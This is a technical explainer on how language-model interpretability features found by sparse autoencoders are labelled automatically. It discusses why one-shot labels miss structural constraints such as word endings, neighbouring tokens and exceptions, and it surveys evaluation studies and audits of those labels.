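# Automated and human labels for language-model features: how one-shot descriptions miss structural constraints

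## Features, labels and structural constraints

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. With language models, they often split the model's internal activity into many small parts, called features, and give each one a label, which is a short description of the text that activates it, such as "third-person singular feminine pronouns". People use labels to find features worth studying and to choose which ones to turn up or down to change a model's behavior, so a wrong label misleads anyone who relies on it.

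Models have far more features than people can read through, so another language model usually labels them in a single pass over a small set of passages, without later testing or revising the labels. These one-shot labels tend to name the right topic or word, but they often leave out structural constraints. For example, a feature may fire on a word only when it is next to a certain other word, or only on words with a certain ending.

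### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "can't" may become "can" followed by "'t". For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is the activity of one neuron, and early interpretability researchers treated the neuron as the natural unit of analysis.

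The neuron turned out to be a poor unit to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short label could describe it accurately. The paper's explanation is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activation vectors. These directions can share neurons without much confusion because only a few of them matter at any one token. Most of the field now uses "feature" to mean one of these directions.

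To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature fires. For feature number *i*:

fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

Here x is the activation vector, b is a fixed offset, and wᵢ is the list of weights for feature *i*. The dot product multiplies wᵢ and x − b entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x − b points the same way as wᵢ. The number cᵢ raises or lowers the threshold for firing. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the feature fires on a token only when fᵢ is positive, with strength fᵢ. The second half, the decoder, then approximates x by adding up the feature directions, each weighted by its fᵢ.

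Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activation, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers choose the number of features, and it has grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained on one layer of GPT-4o, has 2.1 million features, of which 64 can fire on any token, or about 3 in every 100,000.

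This training does not assign meanings to features. Someone has to infer a feature's meaning afterwards from the text on which it fires, and there may not be a clear one. Gao and colleagues concede that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single recognisable pattern. If a feature's activations fit no single pattern, any short label will misdescribe some of them.

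### How labelling became automatic

Researchers once wrote labels by hand, reading passages on which a neuron fired and noting what the passages had in common. SAEs have too many features to label this way. At an assumed and fast pace of five minutes per feature, one person would need about five and a half working years to label a single layer with 131,072 features.

Automated labeling predates the widespread use of SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 in two roles that later work kept. As the explainer, it read passages together with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. As the scorer, it was given only the label and predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The researchers graded each label by how well the predictions tracked the real activations. They ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.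 According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or better, roughly one in 300, the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. These results are a poor guide to what a current model can do, because they come from a 2023 explainer working on neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features.

Attention moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023 and the paper by Bricken and colleagues in October. Features were easier to label than neurons, but there were many more of them, so cost became the obstacle. In July 2024 EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline and estimated that using it to label 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet,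 compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring.

That code grew into Delphi, the library that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used to label features across several models and SAE designs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a write-up of a project from autumn 2025. Its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, still lists Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, as the default explainer. Many of the resulting labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and the text that activates them.

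### A label as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues hold that a good label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Someone given the label and a new passage should be able to tell whether the feature fires on it. A description can be true of every passage on which the feature fires and still fail this test, if it is also true of many passages on which the feature doesn't fire.

The field's standard example is a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI uses it to show two ways a label can go wrong. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers bus stops and polite requests, while "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop". EleutherAI credits the example to Gao and colleagues, whose version has "can't" instead of "won't". They in turn credit Bills and colleagues, who credit Leo Gao in their contribution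 notes with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were too broad. The example has changed a little with each retelling, so it is safer to treat it as a teaching example than as a measurement.

Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error separately. Recall is the share of a feature's real activations that the label predicts, and precision is the share of the label's predictions that are right. The broad label has perfect recall and poor precision, while the narrow one has perfect precision and poor recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an early test of the GPT-4 labels, set the same standard by requiring a neuron to fire on "all and only" the strings that its label picks out. If the neuron fires on all of those strings, the label has perfect precision because every prediction is right. If it fires on no others,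 the label has perfect recall because it misses no activation. The test found high error rates even among the labels in which confidence was highest.

Plain accuracy is a poor single measure of a label when the test set is unbalanced. EleutherAI tested each feature on 50 activating passages and 20 silent ones, so a label that always predicted "fires" would be right in 50 of 70 cases, or 71%, without carrying any information. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of activating passages classified correctly and the share of silent passages classified correctly. A label that always predicts "fires" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

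It matters a great deal which silent passages go into the test. Suppose that 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", and that the scorer applies each label without mistakes. The 20 silent passages could be random text, in which "stop" happens not to occur, or they could all contain "stop" in some other setting. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

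| Label | Silent passages | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | random text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" (too broad) | all contain "stop" | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | random text | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | all contain "stop" | 60% | 100% | 80% |

The broad label looks flawless and beats the narrow one when tested against random text, but it does no better than guessing against other uses of "stop". Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs produce rarer and more specific features.

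When a feature is rare, a label can also have high balanced accuracy even though most of the passages it flags are false positives. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature. If 100 of a million passages activate a feature, a label that flags all 100, plus one in every thousand of the others, has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%. But about 1,000 of the passages it flags are false positives, so its precision on ordinary text is around 9%. High balanced accuracy therefore shows that the label separates activating from non-activating passages in the test, but it is much weaker evidence that a passage the label flags in ordinary text activates the feature.

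Delphi gives a language model a feature's label and uses two main scores to measure how well the model classifies text. Detection measures how well it picks out the whole passages on which the feature fires. Fuzzing measures how well it tells correctly marked trigger tokens from wrongly marked ones.

### Form as opposed to topic

The broad label for "stop" omits a structural constraint, which is a condition on the form of the text, rather than its topic or meaning, that limits when the feature fires. The constraint may concern exact wording, part of a word, word order, grammatical role, a neighbouring token or position in the text. "Don't stop" and "please stop" both concern stopping, so a reader who knew only the topic of each passage could not tell which one activates the feature.

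Other features, by contrast, depend on the topic of the text. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines one in Google's Gemma-2-2b that fires on code for locking and synchronising threads, whether the code is in Python, C++ or Java. It does not fire on "He turned the lock on the door", although the sentence contains the word "lock". A label that names the topic is therefore close to complete.

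Substituting words helps to distinguish grammatical features from features tied to a particular word. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a grammatical feature should keep tracking the same contrast when the vocabulary changes, while a feature tied to a particular word may stop firing when a synonym replaces it. If a feature fires on "stop" in "won't stop" but not on "halt" in "won't halt", it depends on the exact word. If it also fails to fire on "stop" in "will stop", it depends on the preceding "won't" as well.

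Han and colleagues measured a case close to the teaching example. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in the model Qwen3-4b was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When they ran test sentences through the model, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, which fires on the ending of "can't". The label described the right family of words but left out the restriction to "can't". Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar gap in spelling, where a one-shot label gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

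Pure cases of some of these constraints are uncommon, at least in GPT-2. EleutherAI searched for features that depend on absolute position in the text and found that they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer. A search of 1,000 sampled features found a handful that fire only after some small set of preceding tokens (twenty at most). But these strict filters would miss features that mix a topic with a structural condition, or whose condition is a grammatical role that hundreds of different words can fill, so the counts don't give a useful upper limit on how many labels omit a constraint.

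Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any label as a hypothesis about a feature and rank the evidence for it. Selected activating examples alone give weak support. Correct predictions on unseen passages, both activating and silent, give stronger support. The strongest support comes from tests that include near misses, passages that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature silent. A one-shot label written from activating examples alone therefore starts with the weakest support. The explainer is given many examples of "don't stop" and "won't stop", but no near miss such as "bus stop" to rule out the broad label.

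## Writing a first label from activating examples

To write a one-shot label, researchers run text through the model, pick passages where the feature fires, mark the trigger tokens, prompt the explainer with the marked passages, and keep the single answer it returns. Paulo and colleagues published their settings and full prompt, so we can follow a structural constraint through the procedure and see where it can be lost.

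### From raw text to a label

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature fired. That is not much text for rare features. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the researchers used the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%. The choice of text therefore partly determines which features can be labeled.

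They then drew 40 activating examples for each feature from across the range of activation strengths. Each example was 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen English words. Bricken and colleagues had sampled in a similar way with 49 examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also samples across the range, giving the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range.

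The explainer receives each example with delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fires, followed by a list of how strongly it fires on each. In "please don't stop now", the delimiters would enclose only "stop". The word "don't" is unmarked because the feature doesn't fire on it, even though it supplies the condition. The delimiters therefore draw attention to the tokens where the feature fires, rather than to a condition on a neighbouring token.

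The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B. Its task was to describe the patterns that the examples share, with the instruction "Keep your interpretations short and concise". It could ignore uninformative examples but was told not to list possible labels. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". This answer names a type of phrase and a tone but no condition on the surrounding words.

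The last line of the reply becomes the label. The method's appeal is its low cost, which Paulo and colleagues put at $200 per million features. Han and colleagues object that single-pass methods like this one do badly on features that respond to several distinct patterns.

### What activating examples can reveal

It would be easy to conclude that an explainer without near misses has no way to find a constraint. That is too strong, as an invented case shows. Suppose that one "stop" in ten in ordinary text follows a negation such as "don't" or "won't". The explainer receives 20 examples, drawn fairly from all the text on which the feature fires, and every one of them contains a negation. If the feature fired on every "stop", the probability of such a sample would be

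(1/10)²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If the feature fires only after a negation, the probability is 1. No reasonable preference for simple labels could outweigh a ratio of that size, so the examples alone show that the negation matters. Even with five examples, the first probability would be only 1 in 100,000.

The argument requires a rough estimate of how often "stop" follows a negation in general, which a large language model should have from its training. The argument is weaker when the condition is more common. If nine in ten uses of a word meet some condition, 20 examples would all meet it by chance 12% of the time. But a label that omits that condition would still be right for about nine in ten ordinary uses of the word, so the omission matters less.

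Activating examples are less reliable for finding how broad a condition is. If 5% of the activations come from "won't stop" and the rest from "don't stop", a random sample of 20 contains no "won't stop" 36% of the time, and a sample of 40 contains none 13% of the time. An explainer that sees only "don't stop" would have good reason to write a label that is too narrow.

All of this depends on sampling the activating examples fairly. Suppose instead that the feature fires on every "stop", but three times as strongly after a negation. In a large dataset, the 20 strongest examples would all contain a negation, just as they would if the feature required one, so they can't show whether the negation is required or only strengthens firing. In a fair sample of 20 examples, about 18 would contain "stop" without a negation, which would show that the feature doesn't require one.

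### Why explainers miss conditions of form

It is puzzling that labels miss structural constraints if fairly drawn examples often show them. Researchers have offered several explanations, but most rest on argument or a handful of cases, and controlled comparisons are rare.

The absence of near misses is the most obvious candidate, since with one "bus stop" in the prompt, the explainer would not need to reason about how common negations are. Parkhamchuk and Payne blame labels that are too broad or too narrow on a reliance on the strongest examples, without negative cases, weaker activations or adversarial inputs. They based this diagnosis on reading the labels of 50 features and did not measure the effect of adding negative cases to the one-shot prompt. The diagnosis also fits pipelines that use only the strongest examples better than the settings above, which already include weaker ones.

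A later review, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), reports that earlier work found that including non-activating passages in the prompt makes labels more sensitive and less specific. It cites Paulo and colleagues, but their reported comparison appears to be between the strongest activating examples and examples from the whole range, which does not establish what near misses in the prompt would do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes harder passages, on which the labeled feature is silent but a feature with a similar direction fires, but uses them only to test the finished labels.

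The short window is another likely cause. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts, and leave those features to future work. The window can also cut off nearby tokens that a feature depends on, because the trigger can sit anywhere in the 32 tokens. If its position is random, the token just before it is missing from one example in 32, and the token ten places before it is missing from nearly a third, so a strict rule would look like a loose tendency. Conditions on absolute position are even harder to spot, since a 32-token excerpt does not show how far into the text it began. They found that changing the length of the examples made no significant difference to scores, but those scores are a weak test of conditions on context, for reasons given below.

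A language model can also miss constraints on spelling, because it receives a token as a single unit and has to recall its letters. It may not detect, for example, that "menu" and "you" both end in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne say this is why Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "short substrings" for the feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one feature, and the model might have written the same label just because many of the tokens were fragments.

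The request for brevity probably matters less than it seems. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, which is enough for "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A length limit becomes an obstacle only when a feature has several conditions or exceptions. A more basic problem may be that the prompt calls only for a description of what the examples share, and "the word 'stop'" is a correct one. No experiment described here isolates the effect of either instruction.

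Explainers can also get the form wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes replacing the usual pipeline with a trained explainer, describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The baseline label was "third-person singular verbs", and passages written to fit that label did not activate the feature. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but the label replaced an exact word with a whole grammatical class and omitted the film titles. This case was chosen to show the paper's own method at its best, so it is evidence that the error happens but weak evidence of how often it does.

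### How sampling, prompting and the explainer change the result

Paulo and colleagues tested how several choices affect label scores on more than 500 features, varying one setting at a time. The scores below are medians, and chance is about 0.5. In the standard setup, Llama 3.1 70B writes the label from 40 examples drawn from the whole range, without chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer).

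| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Standard settings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |

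Almost any sensible setting produces labels that score far better than a random label, and scores differ by a few points between settings. Scores vary far more between features. Under the standard settings, the middle half of detection scores falls between 0.63 and 0.85.

These scores don't measure which setting recovers structural constraints. The test drew its non-activating passages from random text, and the broad "stop" label already appears flawless on such passages. A setting could therefore help explainers find conditions on context without changing the scores.

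Two features show the effect of sampling more clearly. For the first, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and raised detection from 0.74 to 0.93. The topics in the longer label seem unrelated, but the words share the letters "buff", so the feature may well respond to a piece of a word. If so, the first label described a meaning when the feature responds to spelling, and even the better label did not state the spelling pattern outright.

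The second feature showed the opposite result. The strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague grammatical label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. Weak activations are often noisy, and here they seem to have obscured a clear topic. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw the same noise in the activations below the top of the range, which make up more than 98% of the total. Sampling the whole range makes the explainer's task harder, but it is still the better default for finding constraints because only weaker examples can show that a condition is optional.

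Chain of thought did not improve labels in two tests, although it ought to help with structure. Paulo and colleagues told the model to look for patterns first in the marked words, then in the sentence or the words around them. This did not raise the scores and took much more computing time. In an earlier EleutherAI test, chain of thought made labels worse because the explainer focused on irrelevant details and wrote vague labels. Both tests used Llama models from 2024 that had not been trained to reason at length before answering, so neither result is a good guide to current reasoning models.

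A stronger explainer helps up to a point. Switching from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B added four to six points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the 70B model. The researchers had tuned their prompts on Llama and suggest that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it.

Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual features keep their scores when one part of the pipeline changes. They used the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when the differences between features persist from run to run and near 0 when they do not. For detection, swapping Gemini Flash for GPT-4o mini as the explainer gave 0.75 on the small model Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B. A new random draw of activating examples gave only 0.18 and 0.07, so the random draw affected the scores much more than the choice of explainer did. However, a new draw can change the test passages as well as the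 label, so these figures do not isolate the effect on the label.

The same experiments help explain why the choice of dataset can seem unimportant. Paulo and colleagues found similar median scores with RedPajama and the Pile. Van der Ben and colleagues also found steady averages across four datasets, with mean detection on Pythia between 0.66 and 0.69, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.15, meaning that individual features' scores varied considerably between datasets. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but scores also varied between two collections of general web text.

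Neither of these 2026 papers tests a leading 2026 model as the explainer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses Qwen2.5-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from January 2025. The plateau between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a finding about models from 2024, so it does not establish a limit on what a stronger explainer could find in the same 40 examples.

### Labels from promoted tokens

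Some features are hard to interpret from their activating text, however well researchers sample it. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation. Llama found no useful pattern in the activating text alone. When the researchers also listed tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "her", "she" and "herself", Llama revised its label to mention pronouns for a female subject. This is an output feature, and Parkhamchuk and Payne classified about 15% of the features they examined this way.

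Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of collecting such evidence. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction v and computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's internal activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The largest entries of w mark the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest mark those it suppresses. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the top and bottom 50 tokens. The second method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores change most in each direction.

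The researchers compared these labels with ordinary labels written from activating examples, using thousands of features from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. A label passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

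Labels from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels from promoted tokens did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange, the two methods that use promoted tokens. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream (which carries activity from layer to layer), labels from activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange.

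Prompts that combined activating examples with VocabProj tokens worked best overall. Labels written from them for those Gemma features passed the input test 66.9% of the time, about ten percentage points more than labels written from activating examples alone. EleutherAI had found no significant gain from giving the explainer extra information. The results may differ because Gur-Arieh and colleagues supplied only the five strongest examples, which left more room for improvement.

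The input test can pass a label that omits a constraint. If one in ten sentences generated from the label "the word 'stop'" happens to place a negation before "stop", there is a 41% chance that at least one of five sentences activates the "stop" feature. One activation is enough to pass if no sentence in the other group activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave.

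They also read the ordinary and VocabProj labels for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as in the paper's opening example, where a feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes the idea of war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In another 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text did, and in 13% the two labels had no clear relation.

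Broadening the concept in a label usually makes it worse at capturing structural constraints. Promoted tokens for the "stop" feature might show what tends to follow "don't stop", but not what has to come before it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their methods to work less well on features that words do not express naturally, such as positional features. Promoted tokens are most useful for output features and for features without activating examples. In a sample of 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in the available data, prompts built from promoted tokens and from the resulting labels activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in the model's other main type of layer.

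### Labels from descriptions of internal activity

A newer approach has a model describe internal activity directly in words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a label from the feature's direction alone, which avoids the problems of sampling activating examples for that feature. But the input then contains no passage where a required neighbouring word could appear.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders include a component that describes an activation vector in ordinary prose. One researcher used such descriptions to label 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researcher took the five strongest examples for each feature, cut each one off at the trigger token, and had the autoencoder describe the model's activity at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then condensed the descriptions into a label. For comparison, it also wrote an ordinary label from the same five examples.

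The labels from the autoencoder tended to describe syntax, with phrases such as "incomplete syntactic structures" and "truncated phrases requiring completion", while the ordinary labels named concrete tokens and endings, such as "the suffixes -ifying/-ating". The syntactic labels don't necessarily supply the structural information that one-shot labels lack. The procedure truncates every passage at the trigger, so some of them may describe the truncation rather than the feature. They are also too general to identify which word, ending or neighbour the feature needs.

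Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, even with a more recent explainer than the ones in the table above. The test examples ranked sixth to fifteenth in strength, just below the ones given to the explainer. For one feature, the ordinary label mentioned the online marketplace Redbubble, which appeared in the top three examples. The fourth example was about a shop selling honey, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Scores this low on only 40 features are not enough to rank the two methods, but the Redbubble label clearly includes a detail that the strongest examples share and the feature does not require.

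## Finding what a label has left out

To find what a label omits, someone has to read the text on which the feature fires, work out what the passages share, and check whether the label covers it. Few researchers have done this systematically. Most of the evidence comes from single features that someone noticed while testing a new method. Two projects sorted failures by type. Parkhamchuk and Payne audited 50 labels by hand. In *DECODE* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had three experts use a tool of the same name to diagnose the labels of 16,384 features.

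### Kinds of omitted condition

The most obvious omissions concern parts of words, as with the feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" but is labelled "short substrings". Explainers do catch some of these patterns. *SAEVerbalizer* lists a feature in Gemma 3 27B that fires on "gu" at the start of unrelated words, including "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Neuronpedia's label for it, "Gu followed by letters or syllables", is close to complete. This pattern may be easier to catch than the "u" ending because "gu" is often a token by itself, so an explainer can recognise it without recalling how a longer token is spelled.

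Other labels replace an exact word with its meaning. A second feature in *SAEVerbalizer* always activates most strongly on "forever", but Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Anyone relying on that label would expect the feature to fire on "eternal" too. A third feature fires most strongly on "lively", whether the text is about debates, music or places, and Neuronpedia labels it "energetic social activities and atmospheres". The paper's own method gave "lively atmosphere", which recovers the word but adds "atmosphere", which doesn't fit a lively debate. The researchers chose these cases for contrast. They looked only at the strongest examples, so weaker activations might include synonyms.

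A label can also leave out some of the phrases a feature responds to. Delphi's label for one feature in the audit was "The phrase 'so far'". The human label adds "thus far" and "to date", and specifies that the feature fires on the first word of each phrase. But Gemma 2 processes text from left to right, so the feature's activity at "so" can't depend on whether "far" comes next. In a model of this kind, an apparent condition on the next token is a sign of a prediction. Presumably this feature fires where the earlier text makes such a phrase likely, which would make it at least partly an output feature.

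A feature can depend on layout as well as wording. For another feature in the audit, Delphi produced an exhaustive list of tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which could run experiments on the feature, dropped the list and found a pattern involving paragraph breaks.

Some features follow a rule with an exception. One of the DECODE experts compared features 13143 and 13256 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13256 fired only on "state". Feature 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". Earlier researchers called this pattern "feature absorption", in which a feature appears to track a concept but does not fire on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead.

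Exceptions are harder to spot than the negation before "stop" because the reader has to notice what is missing. Enough representative examples can still reveal a common exception. Suppose "state" makes up 30% of the "sta" words in ordinary text (an invented figure). If feature 13143 did fire on "state", a sample of eight examples, the number the expert saw for each feature, would contain no "state" 6% of the time. A sample of twenty would contain none only 0.08% of the time.

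The writing system can also affect whether a feature fires. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to change the alphabet of a text without changing its language, wording or meaning. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both alphabets of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features fired on the last token. The test covered only features with labels about content, and only cases where they fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often such a feature failed to fire on another version of the same sentence, in a fairly early layer and a late one.

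| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The English and Russian rates are low partly because Karne selected features that fire in those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer because Karne used neither form of Serbian to select features. At layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

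This is a tendency rather than a strict condition, because the features still fired on about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. A feature that did not fire on the last token may have fired earlier in the sentence, so the rates may overstate how often features fail to respond to the content at all.

There are few documented cases of labels omitting grammatical role. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some features for plural nouns and others that help produce plural verbs, but their existence doesn't show that explainers mislabel them. The closest case in the audit is a feature that, according to its human label, fires on grammatical words in nonstandard uses, which is a condition on usage more than on role.

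No feature discussed here has a label that has been shown to omit a condition on word order. Such omissions may be rare or just hard to see. If a feature fires on "dog bites man", its activating examples can't show whether it depends on the order of those three words or only on their presence, so someone would have to test it on "man bites dog".

Explainers also make the opposite mistake of adding a structural condition that doesn't exist. Delphi labeled one feature in the audit as the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. The error may have come from phrases such as "on television", which contain both. So a label that mentions grammar isn't necessarily better than one that names a topic.

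### The 50-feature audit

Parkhamchuk and Payne did their audit in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentored research programme. They took the first 50 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, had Delphi label them with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, and wrote their own label for each feature. A Delphi label passed only if it met all five of their criteria: it had to account for most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two brief sentences, allow for edge cases and weaker activations, set clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

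By that standard, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven lacked sensitivity, which in this audit covers labels that are too narrow or too broad. Another seven described the input text, although the features were really output features. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of those three used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, while the researchers needed only 14.

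The 38% doesn't measure how often labels omit structural constraints. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria themselves, and a judge who cared less about brevity or output effects would have failed fewer labels. Their categories also don't separate errors about form from errors about topic. They count the missed paragraph break as a sensitivity failure but the missed "u" ending as a factual error. The other factual error, the label about "on", isn't an omission of form.

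A label that is too broad may be missing a narrower topic rather than a structural constraint. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia's label connects with web development instructions. Passages written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds specifically to the Dart programming language. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, but missing topics, missing structure or both could explain that tendency.

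The audit gives a rough upper limit on the share of labels that lack a structural constraint. The three unclear labels and the seven for output features do not necessarily misstate which text activates the feature, and the "on" label adds a condition rather than omitting one. That leaves eight of the 50 labels, or 16%, that could lack a structural constraint, and the write-up describes such an omission in only two of them. The true share could exceed 16%, because a label for an output feature can also lack a structural constraint. The sample is also small. If the 50 features were a random draw from the SAE, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate would run from about 26% to 52%.

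The seven output features are a separate problem, because reading the activating text more closely would not be enough to fix their labels. In one case, Delphi described patterns in the input, while the human label described the feature as anticipating a next token related to applications.

### Sorting failures with DECODE

A label can be bad because the explainer described the feature poorly or because no short label would fit the feature. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool, to help researchers distinguish these cases across a whole SAE. They tested it on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

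For each feature, they collected three one-shot labels and 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the strength range. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one label from those examples, and the other two, by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from Neuronpedia. They then gave each label detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Llama was the scorer for detection and fuzzing. The embedding score needs no scorer and uses numerical representations of the text to measure whether the label is closer in meaning to activating passages than to random ones.

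DECODE also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer's label has *p* phrases, each phrase has weight 1/*p*, so a long label counts no more than a short one. The agreement score is

S = (1/N) · Σₖ [(nₖ − 1)/(N − 1)] · Wₖ

Here N is the number of explainers, nₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group *k*, and Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Suppose each of the three explainers writes one phrase. If all three phrases match, S is 1. If only two match, S is (1/3) · (1/2) · 2, or one-third, and if none match, S is 0.

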